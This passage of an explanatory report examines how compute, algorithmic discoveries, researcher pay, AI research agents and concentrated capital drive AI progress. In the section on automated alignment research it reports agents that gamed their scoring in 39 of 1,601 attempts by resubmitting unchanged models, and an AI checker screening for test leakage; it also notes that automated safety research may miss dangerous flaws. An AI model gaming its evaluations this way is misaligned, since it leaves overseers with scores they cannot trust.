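Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to individual discoveries. They took a small modern language model, replaced one improvement at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, the improvements made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design for language models before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the gains partly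 overlapped. Even with generous allowances for better data and other improvements the researchers couldn't test, the total came to about 76, nearly 300 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from discoveries that help more as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformers' advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If the trend continued to the compute budget of a typical notable model in 2023, which was well below that of the largest models, the LSTM would need about 350 times as much compute.

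The other such discovery was how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule that favoured larger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that model size and data should grow equally fast, a result known as Chinchilla after the model they trained to test it. The two rules give similar results on small models, but at 2023 budgets the newer one reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

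| Source of the gain, at 2023 budgets | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total (in logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| From the 2020 rule to Chinchilla | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at every size | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

If a transformer's efficiency advantage over the older LSTM design grows with compute, measured "algorithmic progress" can continue even when nobody discovers anything. A lab could train the same transformer design with more compute each year, and its advantage over an LSTM would keep growing. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a transformer with one later improvement, mixture of experts, which they count as doubling its efficiency at every size. As compute budgets grow, this model's measured advantage over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but it stays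 twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. Some of the credit that earlier studies gave to researchers would therefore belong to the growth in compute.

The main weakness is that the experiments were small. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, so the factor of 352 is an extrapolation. Hardly anyone has tried to tune LSTMs at large scale, and better settings might narrow their gap with transformers. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two trends 25% larger or smaller, the two big discoveries still accounted for most of the gain.

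Ho and colleagues had considered gains that grow with scale and judged them negligible, because adding them barely improved the fit to the historical data. But labs adopted new methods in the same years that they bought more compute, so the two effects are hard to separate in those data. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are better evidence on this point, even with small models, because an experiment can vary one and hold the other constant.

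Both studies may underestimate the contribution of data. Epoch AI suggests that better data could explain most of the measured progress, and warns that relaxing some assumptions could change the estimates almost tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test data, though they cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. People who select and clean training data may therefore be more valuable than their reputation suggests, since most famous papers are about model design.

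The history also ends in 2023, before reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to these models was worth as much as ten times more pre-training compute, although the models cost more to run. That would make it a larger gain than Chinchilla, and it came from a few labs within about a year.

Gains that depend on scale may help explain why Whitfill and Wu got two answers. When an improvement works equally well at every size, researchers can test it on small models, and a clever design can replace a lot of compute. For something like Chinchilla, small experiments would have shown almost no benefit. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could even harm small models and help large ones. A lab with few chips would discard such a method. So the elasticity may be high for routine improvements and close to zero for the most important discoveries.

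### "The Bitter Lesson"

The best-known case for compute is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training programs by trial and error). Sutton (2019) wrote that over 70 years of AI research, "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers usually plan as if the amount of compute were fixed, so they try to improve their programs by building in human knowledge. This often helps at first, but compute keeps getting cheaper, and within a few years a simpler method that can use more of it does better.

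Sutton gives chess as one example. Many researchers had tried to write programs that used human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

The opposite view is that compute became useful only because a few people had the right ideas. The transformer is the best example. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time, while a transformer can process all the words in a passage at once during training, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1 times a year. At that rate, a 352-fold gain equals a little over four years of growth. If nobody had invented the transformer, labs might have taken until 2027 to reach the abilities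 of 2023, at a far higher cost.

The inventors probably brought progress forward by less than four years, because someone else would eventually have had a similar idea. If that had taken two years, they brought progress forward by two years, which is still a lot for eight people. Smaller ideas also matter beyond their efficiency gains. Gundlach and colleagues note that some changes save little compute but keep training stable, and that the largest runs might fail without them.

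The two views conflict less than they seem to. Sutton argues only against ideas that build in what people already know. General methods that improve with more compute are also ideas, and somebody has to find them. The disagreement that matters for hiring is about how many such methods remain to be found, and whether an expensive researcher is much more likely to find one than anyone else. Two discoveries in eleven years are too few to settle either question.

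A company also can't count on keeping the benefit of a great discovery. Google published the transformer and DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling results, and every competitor could then use them for free. Labs now publish less, so the next discovery of that size might stay secret longer.

The routine improvements are a better guide to the value of most hires, and even these are worth a lot at frontier scale. A method that made training 1.5 times as efficient would have cut the cost of OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 from $480 million to $320 million. The $160 million saved would pay for about two years of a $300 million package. A lab that already uses many such methods would save less, since their benefits overlap.

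Because the largest gains appeared only at large scale, Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on compute, such as shortages of power or chips, would also slow the discovery of better methods. If they are right, a company short of chips couldn't make up for it by hiring, however good the recruits were.

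## Can money buy research from AI systems instead of people?

Frontier labs now give many research tasks to AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a long job by itself, writing code, running it and acting on the results. A lab can get more of this labour by running more copies of the model, which requires only compute. It doesn't have to recruit people who might later take their knowledge to a rival. Romer complained that extra spending on a fixed number of scientists only raises their pay, but the number of agents can grow as fast as the supply of chips.

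Anthropic has published some early figures on what research by AI agents costs. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes nine agents working on an open problem in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. They had to find a way to train a strong model using only a weaker model to supervise it. After a combined 800 hours, they had closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct answers, according to Anthropic. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent per hour, including the training runs. One $300 million pay package costs $75 million a year, which at that rate would keep about 390 agents working day and night.

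The agents need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. A lab that is already short of compute would have to cut back on experiments to run more agents. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is low, the extra agents would not make up for the lost experiments.

### Which tasks still need people?

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people at OpenAI set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a system.

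By November, OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours and a failed attempt is useless. Handing it to an agent then saves an average of 83 minutes, before counting the time the researcher spends explaining the task and checking the result. If that takes half an hour, the researcher gains 53 minutes on average, but if it takes an hour and a half, the researcher loses 7.

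These figures will soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Agents against 28 researchers

Agents do much better when a computer can score the result and each attempt is cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to correct ten common faults in language models, including deception, making up claims, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The agents worked on small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

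For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research, and five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five repeatedly proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. The agent then posted the score for the others to see and build on. A separate AI system read the code and rejected any method that used test questions or copied answers from a stronger model.

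On each test, Chen and colleagues scored a method by the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. A method that raised a model's result from 60% to 90%, for example, closed three-quarters of the gap. They combined the scores from three to five tests by taking the geometric mean, so a method that left even one test unimproved scored zero overall. They also excluded methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

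The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the humans, according to Anthropic.

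Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $130, plus the cost of the chips for training. The researchers submitted 30 ideas. If each idea took eight hours, their pay would come to about $5,100 per fault.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per fault and kept the best. Researchers at frontier labs might also have done better than these participants. A second comparison is more convincing. Agents started from an experienced researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups of runs did about equally well, so the researchers' ideas added no measurable benefit on problems like these, although all the agents had read the same published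 work by people.

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a commercial model. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Training on the best set gave that version an alignment score of 65%, close to the 72% that Anthropic reached with its full alignment training. The score covers only the same ten faults.

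People still have to monitor the agents, which cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a better score by chance.

### Choosing what to try

Trying 150 methods is practical when each one needs half an hour on a single chip. If each needed a $15 million experiment, the same search would cost $2.25 billion. A lab that runs large experiments has to reject most ideas before testing them, and agents are much worse at that.

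In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of the 92 pairs that experts had scored. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, so the model's advantage over chance was a little over a third of the researchers' advantage. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points.

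Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, agreeing with the experts 69% of the time. If those pairs are among the 92, it agreed with the experts on only about four of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answers the question. That may be fixable, and they think future models could close the gap.

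Two other models in the study, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance. Both were among the best on general tests of agents' work, so research judgement doesn't seem to improve automatically with general ability.

People also have to judge finished research, which can be just as hard. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that a lab that automates its safety research could wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is safe. This could happen even if no agent tries to deceive anyone, because human reviewers may miss errors in work that is hard to check. Where checking takes an expert almost as long as doing the research, cheap agents save little.

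### Are the labs moving faster?

Google has given two different answers. In October its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end. Google had automated some parts of the work, but people were still involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build its own successors. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents already control part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini models.

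Both answers could be true if the agents became much more useful in those two months. The speakers also had different incentives. A large speed-up in a safety report would pressure Google to add safeguards, while investors like to hear that progress is accelerating. Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, has said self-improving AI is becoming a key part of the case for investing in AI, according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*. The October finding is stronger evidence because it came from a formal assessment, but it is also older.

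The evidence of a speed-up is better for Anthropic, which METR assessed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help probably explained most of the increase. If it explained 60%, the models would have improved 1.4 times as fast as in the earlier period without that help. The share is hard to estimate because Anthropic's spending on compute almost quadrupled in the year to mid-2026.

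Anthropic has also reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, but some colleagues disagreed. The inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. For example, if research depends equally on code and on everything else researchers do, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between them, eight times as much code multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8. If agents write three times as many lines to do the same job, the multiplier falls to about 1.6.

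OpenAI's researchers are also writing code faster and running more experiments. Their use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. At that rate it would grow 4,096-fold in a year, so the pace can't last. The figure also doesn't show how much OpenAI gains from the agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than such figures because research has many other bottlenecks.

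### Will researchers' pay rise or fall?

If AI agents can replace researchers, labs will stop paying a premium for people. But if agents only carry out what researchers decide, each decision will affect far more work, and researchers who make good decisions will become more valuable.

Epoch AI's example of superstars shows how one could follow the other. In it, a very good researcher gets useful results from two experiments in ten, and a superstar from three. Suppose a useful result is worth $5 million, and one person can run ten experiments a year alone or direct 100 with agents. The table shows how much each person adds to what the agents would achieve by themselves.

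| What agents can do | A very good researcher adds | A superstar adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 million | $15 million |
| Run experiments, but pick a useful one only 1 time in 10 | $50 million | $100 million |
| Choose as well as a very good researcher | Nothing | $50 million |
| Choose as well as a superstar | Nothing | Nothing |

A superstar's value could therefore rise almost sevenfold before it collapses, while the very good researcher's value collapses sooner. The example assumes that the lab has enough compute for everyone to direct 100 experiments. A lab with enough for only 1,000 experiments a year needs 100 people without agents and ten with them. It would keep the ten with the best judgement. The other 90 would compete for fewer jobs, so most researchers' pay could fall while pay at the top still rose.

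The TASTE results suggest that agents still choose badly, which points to higher pay for the best researchers. When Lilian Weng returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines Lab, it put her in charge of its work on recursive self-improvement, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). That also points to higher pay, because even a project meant to automate research apparently needs a well-known researcher to lead it. The experiment by Chen and colleagues points to lower pay, but only for work that a computer can score easily. Pay for the best researchers will therefore probably rise further, though perhaps not for long if OpenAI comes close to its 2028 target.

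The Next Web reports that some researchers sense that an opportunity is ending and want to secure shares before their company goes public. They may fear automation, but people who expected only a stock-market listing would do the same.

The risk of automation also changes which terms researchers should ask for. Suppose a researcher joins a lab in December 2026 on a $300 million package that vests evenly over four years, and the lab no longer needs them in March 2028. About $94 million will have vested by then, and the researcher will normally lose the rest if dismissed. Researchers who expect this should insist on shares that vest immediately, which some of Meta's recruits reportedly received, though labs that expect it should refuse to grant them.

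## Does concentrated capital bring AGI closer?

To run more AI agents or experiments, a lab has to buy or rent more chips, and a few very rich companies are paying for a large part of the world's supply. The amount they spend could by itself bring AGI closer. Whether concentrating that money in a few companies helps is a separate question, since the same sum could be divided among five companies or fifty.

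### From money to chips

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on data centres and what goes into them. The figure comes from a Bloomberg count cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta more than $800 billion.

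The total looks smaller as a yearly figure. About $1.3 trillion of it is for leases that haven't started, some of which run for 30 years. If the leases average 15 years, they will cost less than $90 billion a year. The rest includes some orders unrelated to data centres, such as content deals at Alphabet and Amazon. Capital spending is a better guide to what companies are building now. Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, citing the Financial Times, puts the expected figure for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $745 billion in 2026.

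Some of this money never becomes extra computing power. If chip factories are already at full capacity, higher bids only raise the price of chips, just as defence budgets raised the pay of American physicists in the 1980s. Factories can expand over several years, so money increases the supply of chips more readily than the supply of experienced researchers. Labs also use a large part of their chips to serve customers rather than to do research.

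The computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

Most of the growth depends on rising budgets. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, studied 500 systems and found that performance had doubled every nine months while hardware cost had doubled every year. Performance per dollar therefore doubled only about every three years, a gain of 26% a year. The table shows how much new capacity each quarter would add after three years at different growth rates. The last row assumes that spending stays flat and only the chips improve.

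| Growth per year | After three years | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold, as in 2023 | 216 times as much | 7.8 |
| 2.5-fold, as since 2024 | about 16 times as much | 4 |
| 1.26-fold, with flat spending | twice as much | 1 |

AI systems tend to improve by a similar amount each time compute doubles. By that measure, three years at the current rate bring about half as much progress as three years at the 2023 rate, even though they multiply compute by 16 rather than 216.

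A single lab's chip purchases can grow faster than the world's supply only if the lab takes a larger share of it. Suppose a lab buys 5% of the world's new chips and quadruples its purchases every year while the total supply grows 2.5-fold. Its share rises by 60% a year, to about 20% after three years and more than half after five. So if supply keeps growing at its current rate, a lab that tries to quadruple its purchases every year will either come to hold much of the industry's capital or fail to get the chips.

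### Does each dollar buy less progress?

In many fields, it has taken more and more research effort to keep up the same rate of progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measures research productivity by dividing the growth rate that research produced by the number of researchers, estimated from research spending and wages. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in 1971. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

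Progress can continue despite this. The chip industry maintained its pace for decades, but only because companies kept raising their research budgets. On a fixed budget, growth would have become slower and slower.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply the same idea to AI. If *A* is the efficiency of a lab's training methods and *E* is the compute it uses for experiments, then in their model

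d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

The left side is the speed at which methods improve. A *β* above zero means that each further percentage gain is harder to find once the easy ones are gone, and a *λ* below 1 again allows for repeated work. After a while, methods improve at a steady rate of

growth of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth of *E*

So better methods also depend on a growing supply of chips. If experimental compute stopped growing, researchers would still find improvements, but more and more slowly.

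Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do software tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate over roughly the same years, so a tenfold increase in compute coincided with a roughly tenfold increase in task length. The increase in task length includes the benefit of better methods found during that period.

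If the relationship is causal, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The data alone can't establish causation, because labs were also hiring people and collecting better data in the same years. Whitfill and colleagues therefore compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family used nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, capability rose roughly linearly with compute across a ten-thousandfold range. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after a correction for models with too little training data for their size.

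The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, but the result is still fairly good evidence that more compute produces more capable models. Whether the returns are diminishing depends on the measure. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling research, ten times the compute reduced a model's error in predicting text by only about 11%, which sounds like a poor return. But if the same increase lets an agent finish a ten-hour task instead of a one-hour task, customers may find it worth far more than ten times the price. Neither measure shows how much compute AGI would take, since a company can define AGI to include much more than software.

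### Large companies or many rivals?

The economist Joseph Schumpeter made the best-known case for large companies in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). A large company can pay for research out of its profits, survive several failures, and use a successful invention across a bigger business. Market power also lets it keep more of the reward, because competitors can't immediately copy the product and drive down its price. If profits vanished as soon as a rival caught up, few companies would risk billions on an uncertain project.

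Kenneth Arrow (1962) argued the opposite in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. A company with a secure monopoly has less to gain from an invention that replaces its own product than an outsider does. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from an old product and could earn $15 billion from a new one. The invention is worth $5 billion a year to that company and $15 billion to an outsider who could take over the market. If they face the same costs, the outsider will accept a much riskier project.

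Google's slowness in turning LaMDA into a product, which had frustrated Shazeer, fits Arrow's argument quite well, because Google had search advertising to protect and OpenAI didn't. But an established company has a strong reason to invent once it expects an outsider to do so anyway. In the example, the company would then be choosing between earning $15 billion and losing the $10 billion it already has. Google's huge investment since 2022 fits that version of the argument.

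Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found evidence for both sides. They compared profit margins and patents at just over 300 British companies from 1973 to 1994, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often. Innovation rose with competition up to a point, then fell. They argue that competition pushes companies with similar technology to innovate to get ahead of one another. A company far behind has less reason to try, because competition will erode its profit even if it catches up.

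The three leading labs, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are currently close together, and according to the theory, companies in that position respond to competition by innovating more. Labs further back have a harder choice about whether to keep competing. Poolside, for example, gave up building frontier models when it couldn't raise money for chips. A merger of the three leaders would therefore probably slow progress, but progress might be even slower in a market of thirty weak labs.

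That cautious reading relies on an old study of British manufacturers, which didn't need $10 billion to test an idea in the 1970s. The study also measured innovation by patents, which are a poor measure of research that companies keep secret. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, found a mildly negative relationship in American data rather than an inverted U. Because these general studies don't show how many AI labs would be best, the specific costs of competing at this scale matter more.

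### How large does a frontier lab have to be?

Dividing capital too finely would leave nobody able to train a frontier model. The leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and cost $7 billion in hardware alone, according to Pilz and colleagues. If the cost of the leading system keeps doubling every year, the leading system of March 2028 will cost $56 billion. An investor with $560 billion could then equip ten labs with such a system, or a hundred labs with a tenth of the hardware each.

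The largest data centres have been growing even faster than the industry's quarterly additions. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A big site makes it easier to run thousands of chips as one machine, which favours companies that can borrow enough to build such a site.

A lab doesn't have to own a record-breaking data centre to train a good model. OpenAI's final training runs took less than a tenth of its research compute in 2024, and a lab can rent capacity for a run of a few months. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the original Colossus data centre and Anthropic as its user. Ownership of data centres can therefore become more concentrated than research, as long as the owners rent to competitors. An owner that also builds models could refuse or raise the price when a competitor most needs the chips.

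Competition also wastes compute when labs repeat each other's work in secret. Suppose four labs run 250 experiments each, of which 100 are the same at every lab and 150 are unique to each. Together they run only 700 different experiments, and each lab knows the results of 250. One large lab with the same total budget could run 1,000 different experiments and share every result with its staff. The waste is smaller in practice because researchers change jobs, some labs publish, and a repeated experiment can reveal a mistake.

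The large lab has a different weakness. Its managers may put everything into one idea. Suppose four routes to a breakthrough each have an independent 20% chance of success. If four labs each choose a different route, there is a 59% chance that at least one succeeds. A single lab on one route would match that only if its extra money made the route about three times as likely to work. It could fund all four routes, but then each team would again have a quarter of the compute.

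Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A Narrowing of AI Research?*, analysed the topics of published AI papers and found that companies' work was less varied than universities', and that the variety of the field as a whole had stopped growing. The study predates the current boom, and companies may have concentrated on deep learning because it worked. More labs also add little variety if they all train similar transformers on similar data, as most do.

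### DeepSeek and the cost of following

The Chinese lab DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, is the usual counterexample to the claim that only concentrated capital can produce frontier models. It released a language model called V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model called R1 the next month. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests. Investors began to doubt that AI needed so many chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day.

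DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, based on the rental price of 2,048 Nvidia chips. That figure excluded staff and all earlier research and experiments, though many people compared it with the billions that American labs spend. DeepSeek's total spending on research compute would be about $58 million if the final run took the same share as OpenAI's did, or about $25 million if it took MiniMax's larger share. Both estimates are far below the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024.

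DeepSeek's hardware was worth much more than that. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the servers it shared with the hedge fund had cost about $1.6 billion. So DeepSeek had a rich owner and a lot of chips, but far less capital than its American rivals. Its engineers also used their chips unusually well.

Matching a capability costs less than reaching it first, which explains part of DeepSeek's success. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about 3.5 each year. At that rate, a lab that reaches the leader's level a year later needs about 29% of the leader's training compute, and one that arrives two years later needs about 8%. The later lab also knows that the goal is reachable, can learn from published papers and models, and avoids paying for many of the leader's failed experiments.

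Chinese labs were behind in late 2026 but still competitive. In September, Z.ai trailed the leading model by six points on Artificial Analysis' index, and on the harder index that followed, Moonshot AI trailed OpenAI by 16. In early 2025, Z.ai was spending on research compute at about one-eleventh of Anthropic's rate. That difference gave Anthropic a real lead, but Z.ai remained competitive.

DeepSeek's methods have also spread to other companies, such as Thinking Machines, because competitors can study the models that Chinese labs release. Open releases give smaller labs as a group some of the advantage that a large lab gets from sharing results internally.

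Concentrated capital seems to make new AI abilities arrive sooner, perhaps by a year or two. Smaller labs soon find cheaper ways to produce them, which can also help the leading labs. Smaller labs would have less to copy if nobody paid for the expensive first attempt.

### Billions of dollars and fifty people

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the startup that Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, tries to avoid two of the usual drawbacks of a large lab by having no products to distract its researchers and only about 50 employees. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* estimates that SSI has raised about $8 billion, or $160 million per employee. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives the total as $7 billion.

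Nvidia invested about $5 billion in SSI in July 2026, though neither company officially disclosed the amount. In their joint announcement, Nvidia (2026) and SSI said that the money and access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems would increase SSI's compute by an order of magnitude. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, quotes SSI's explanation that "we reached the point where our research is worth scaling". The plan is to reach the higher level of compute within 12 months.

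FutureSearch says SSI has released no model, product or paper in more than two years, and gives it a 3% chance of showing anything in 2026. Globes reported in late August that SSI might soon present a language model, but FutureSearch says this did not happen. Investors valued the company at $32 billion, only slightly more than its $30 billion valuation in March 2025.

This doesn't prove that the research has failed. SSI planned from the start not to sell products along the way, and publishing a good idea would let labs with far more chips use it. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, Sutskever is looking at "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", a direction that a lab with a billion customers might neglect. Success would be a strong argument for funding outsiders with unusual ideas. Until SSI releases something, people outside the company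 can't tell whether its research is working.

SSI is also a less extreme case of concentrated capital than it appears. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, more than SSI has ever raised. SSI tests whether a small, expensive team with a moderate amount of compute can find something the large labs missed. Its founders now want ten times the chips, so they evidently don't think the team is enough.

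Nvidia may have invested for reasons that have little to do with Sutskever's ideas. SSI had mainly used Google's chips, and The Decoder notes that the deal helps Nvidia keep Google out as a rival supplier. A chip maker that gives a lab money to buy its chips gets some of that money back as sales. This kind of investment can continue for a while even if no one else believes the research will pay off.

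### Can the spending continue?

The companies paying for most of the data centres are running out of their own cash. Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. Meta's fell 91% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*. By October it was negative at Meta and Alphabet, Stanciuc reports. Oracle's turned negative before theirs, and the company expects it to be positive again in 2028.

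In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would need outside funding for spending to keep growing faster than that cash. Suppose the four largest spenders' operating cash in 2026 exactly equals their expected capital spending of $745 billion. If their cash then grows 20% a year while their spending doubles each year, they would need to raise about $600 billion in 2027 and $1.9 trillion in 2028.

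Seven large technology companies already have about $770 billion of debt and lease obligations on their books, according to a Morgan Stanley analysis described in Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). Another $3 trillion or so of AI commitments doesn't appear on their balance sheets. These commitments overlap with Bloomberg's $3 trillion, so adding the two would count some of the money twice.

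Investors disagree about how long this spending can last. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted the analyst Gil Luria paraphrasing a complaint shareholders were making to the companies: "you're investing all our money". Rishi Jaluria of RBC Capital told the Financial Times that he saw basically no end to the growth in capital spending. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, compares the present with the early years of its cloud business, when it also invested long before customers arrived. That business became very profitable, but Amazon risked far less on it.

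Part of the risk is that the same few companies depend on one another, which makes a funding shock at one more likely to spread. According to a report summarised on TweakTown, the build-out will succeed only if companies like OpenAI and Anthropic can keep raising enough money to meet their commitments. If investors stopped funding one of them, the owners of its data centres would lose a major customer, and those owners' lenders might become more cautious. But Alphabet and Meta have profitable advertising businesses, so they could keep paying for some research after a startup had run out of money.

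### What a slowdown would do to the forecasts

Whitfill and colleagues used their model to estimate how long a slowdown would delay AI progress. They used OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, reported in 2025, in which spending stays close to the earlier trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. They assumed that chips would keep improving at the same rate.

On the old trend, AI agents would complete month-long software tasks half the time by 2029, but with the slowdown they would reach that level in 2033. An 80% success rate on such tasks would come seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer for the harder goal because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. A goal that labs reach before 2028 would hardly be delayed.

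This forecast is for slower growth, and a complete stall would be worse. If spending stopped rising and performance per dollar doubled every three years, the model implies that the length of tasks agents can complete would eventually double every three years too, instead of every seven months. The change wouldn't be immediate, because chips last several years and a lab with flat annual spending would keep adding new ones to those it already had.

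Hiring more researchers wouldn't make up for much of the loss. Suppose that training compute and better methods each contribute half of progress, that researchers account for 30% of what goes into better methods and compute for the rest, and that staff and compute have been growing at the same rate. If compute growth then halved while staff kept growing as before, progress would slow to about 58% of its old rate, compared with 50% if staff growth halved too.

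The forecasts could be too pessimistic if AI systems take over enough of the research. The main model assumes that compute, not labour, limits the search for better methods, which rules out rapid recursive self-improvement on a fixed number of chips. METR's finding that AI had probably helped speed up Anthropic's progress gives some reason to doubt that assumption, but Anthropic's compute was also growing very fast. Nobody has yet seen whether AI systems doing research can keep up that pace when their lab stops getting more chips.

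A slowdown would probably also leave fewer companies holding the remaining capital. Startups that depend on a new funding round every year would run short of money first, as Poolside did, and richer companies could then hire their staff and rent their data centres cheaply. Someone would still use the chips, but there would be fewer labs to try unusual ideas.

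## How do ambition and rivalry turn investment into a race?

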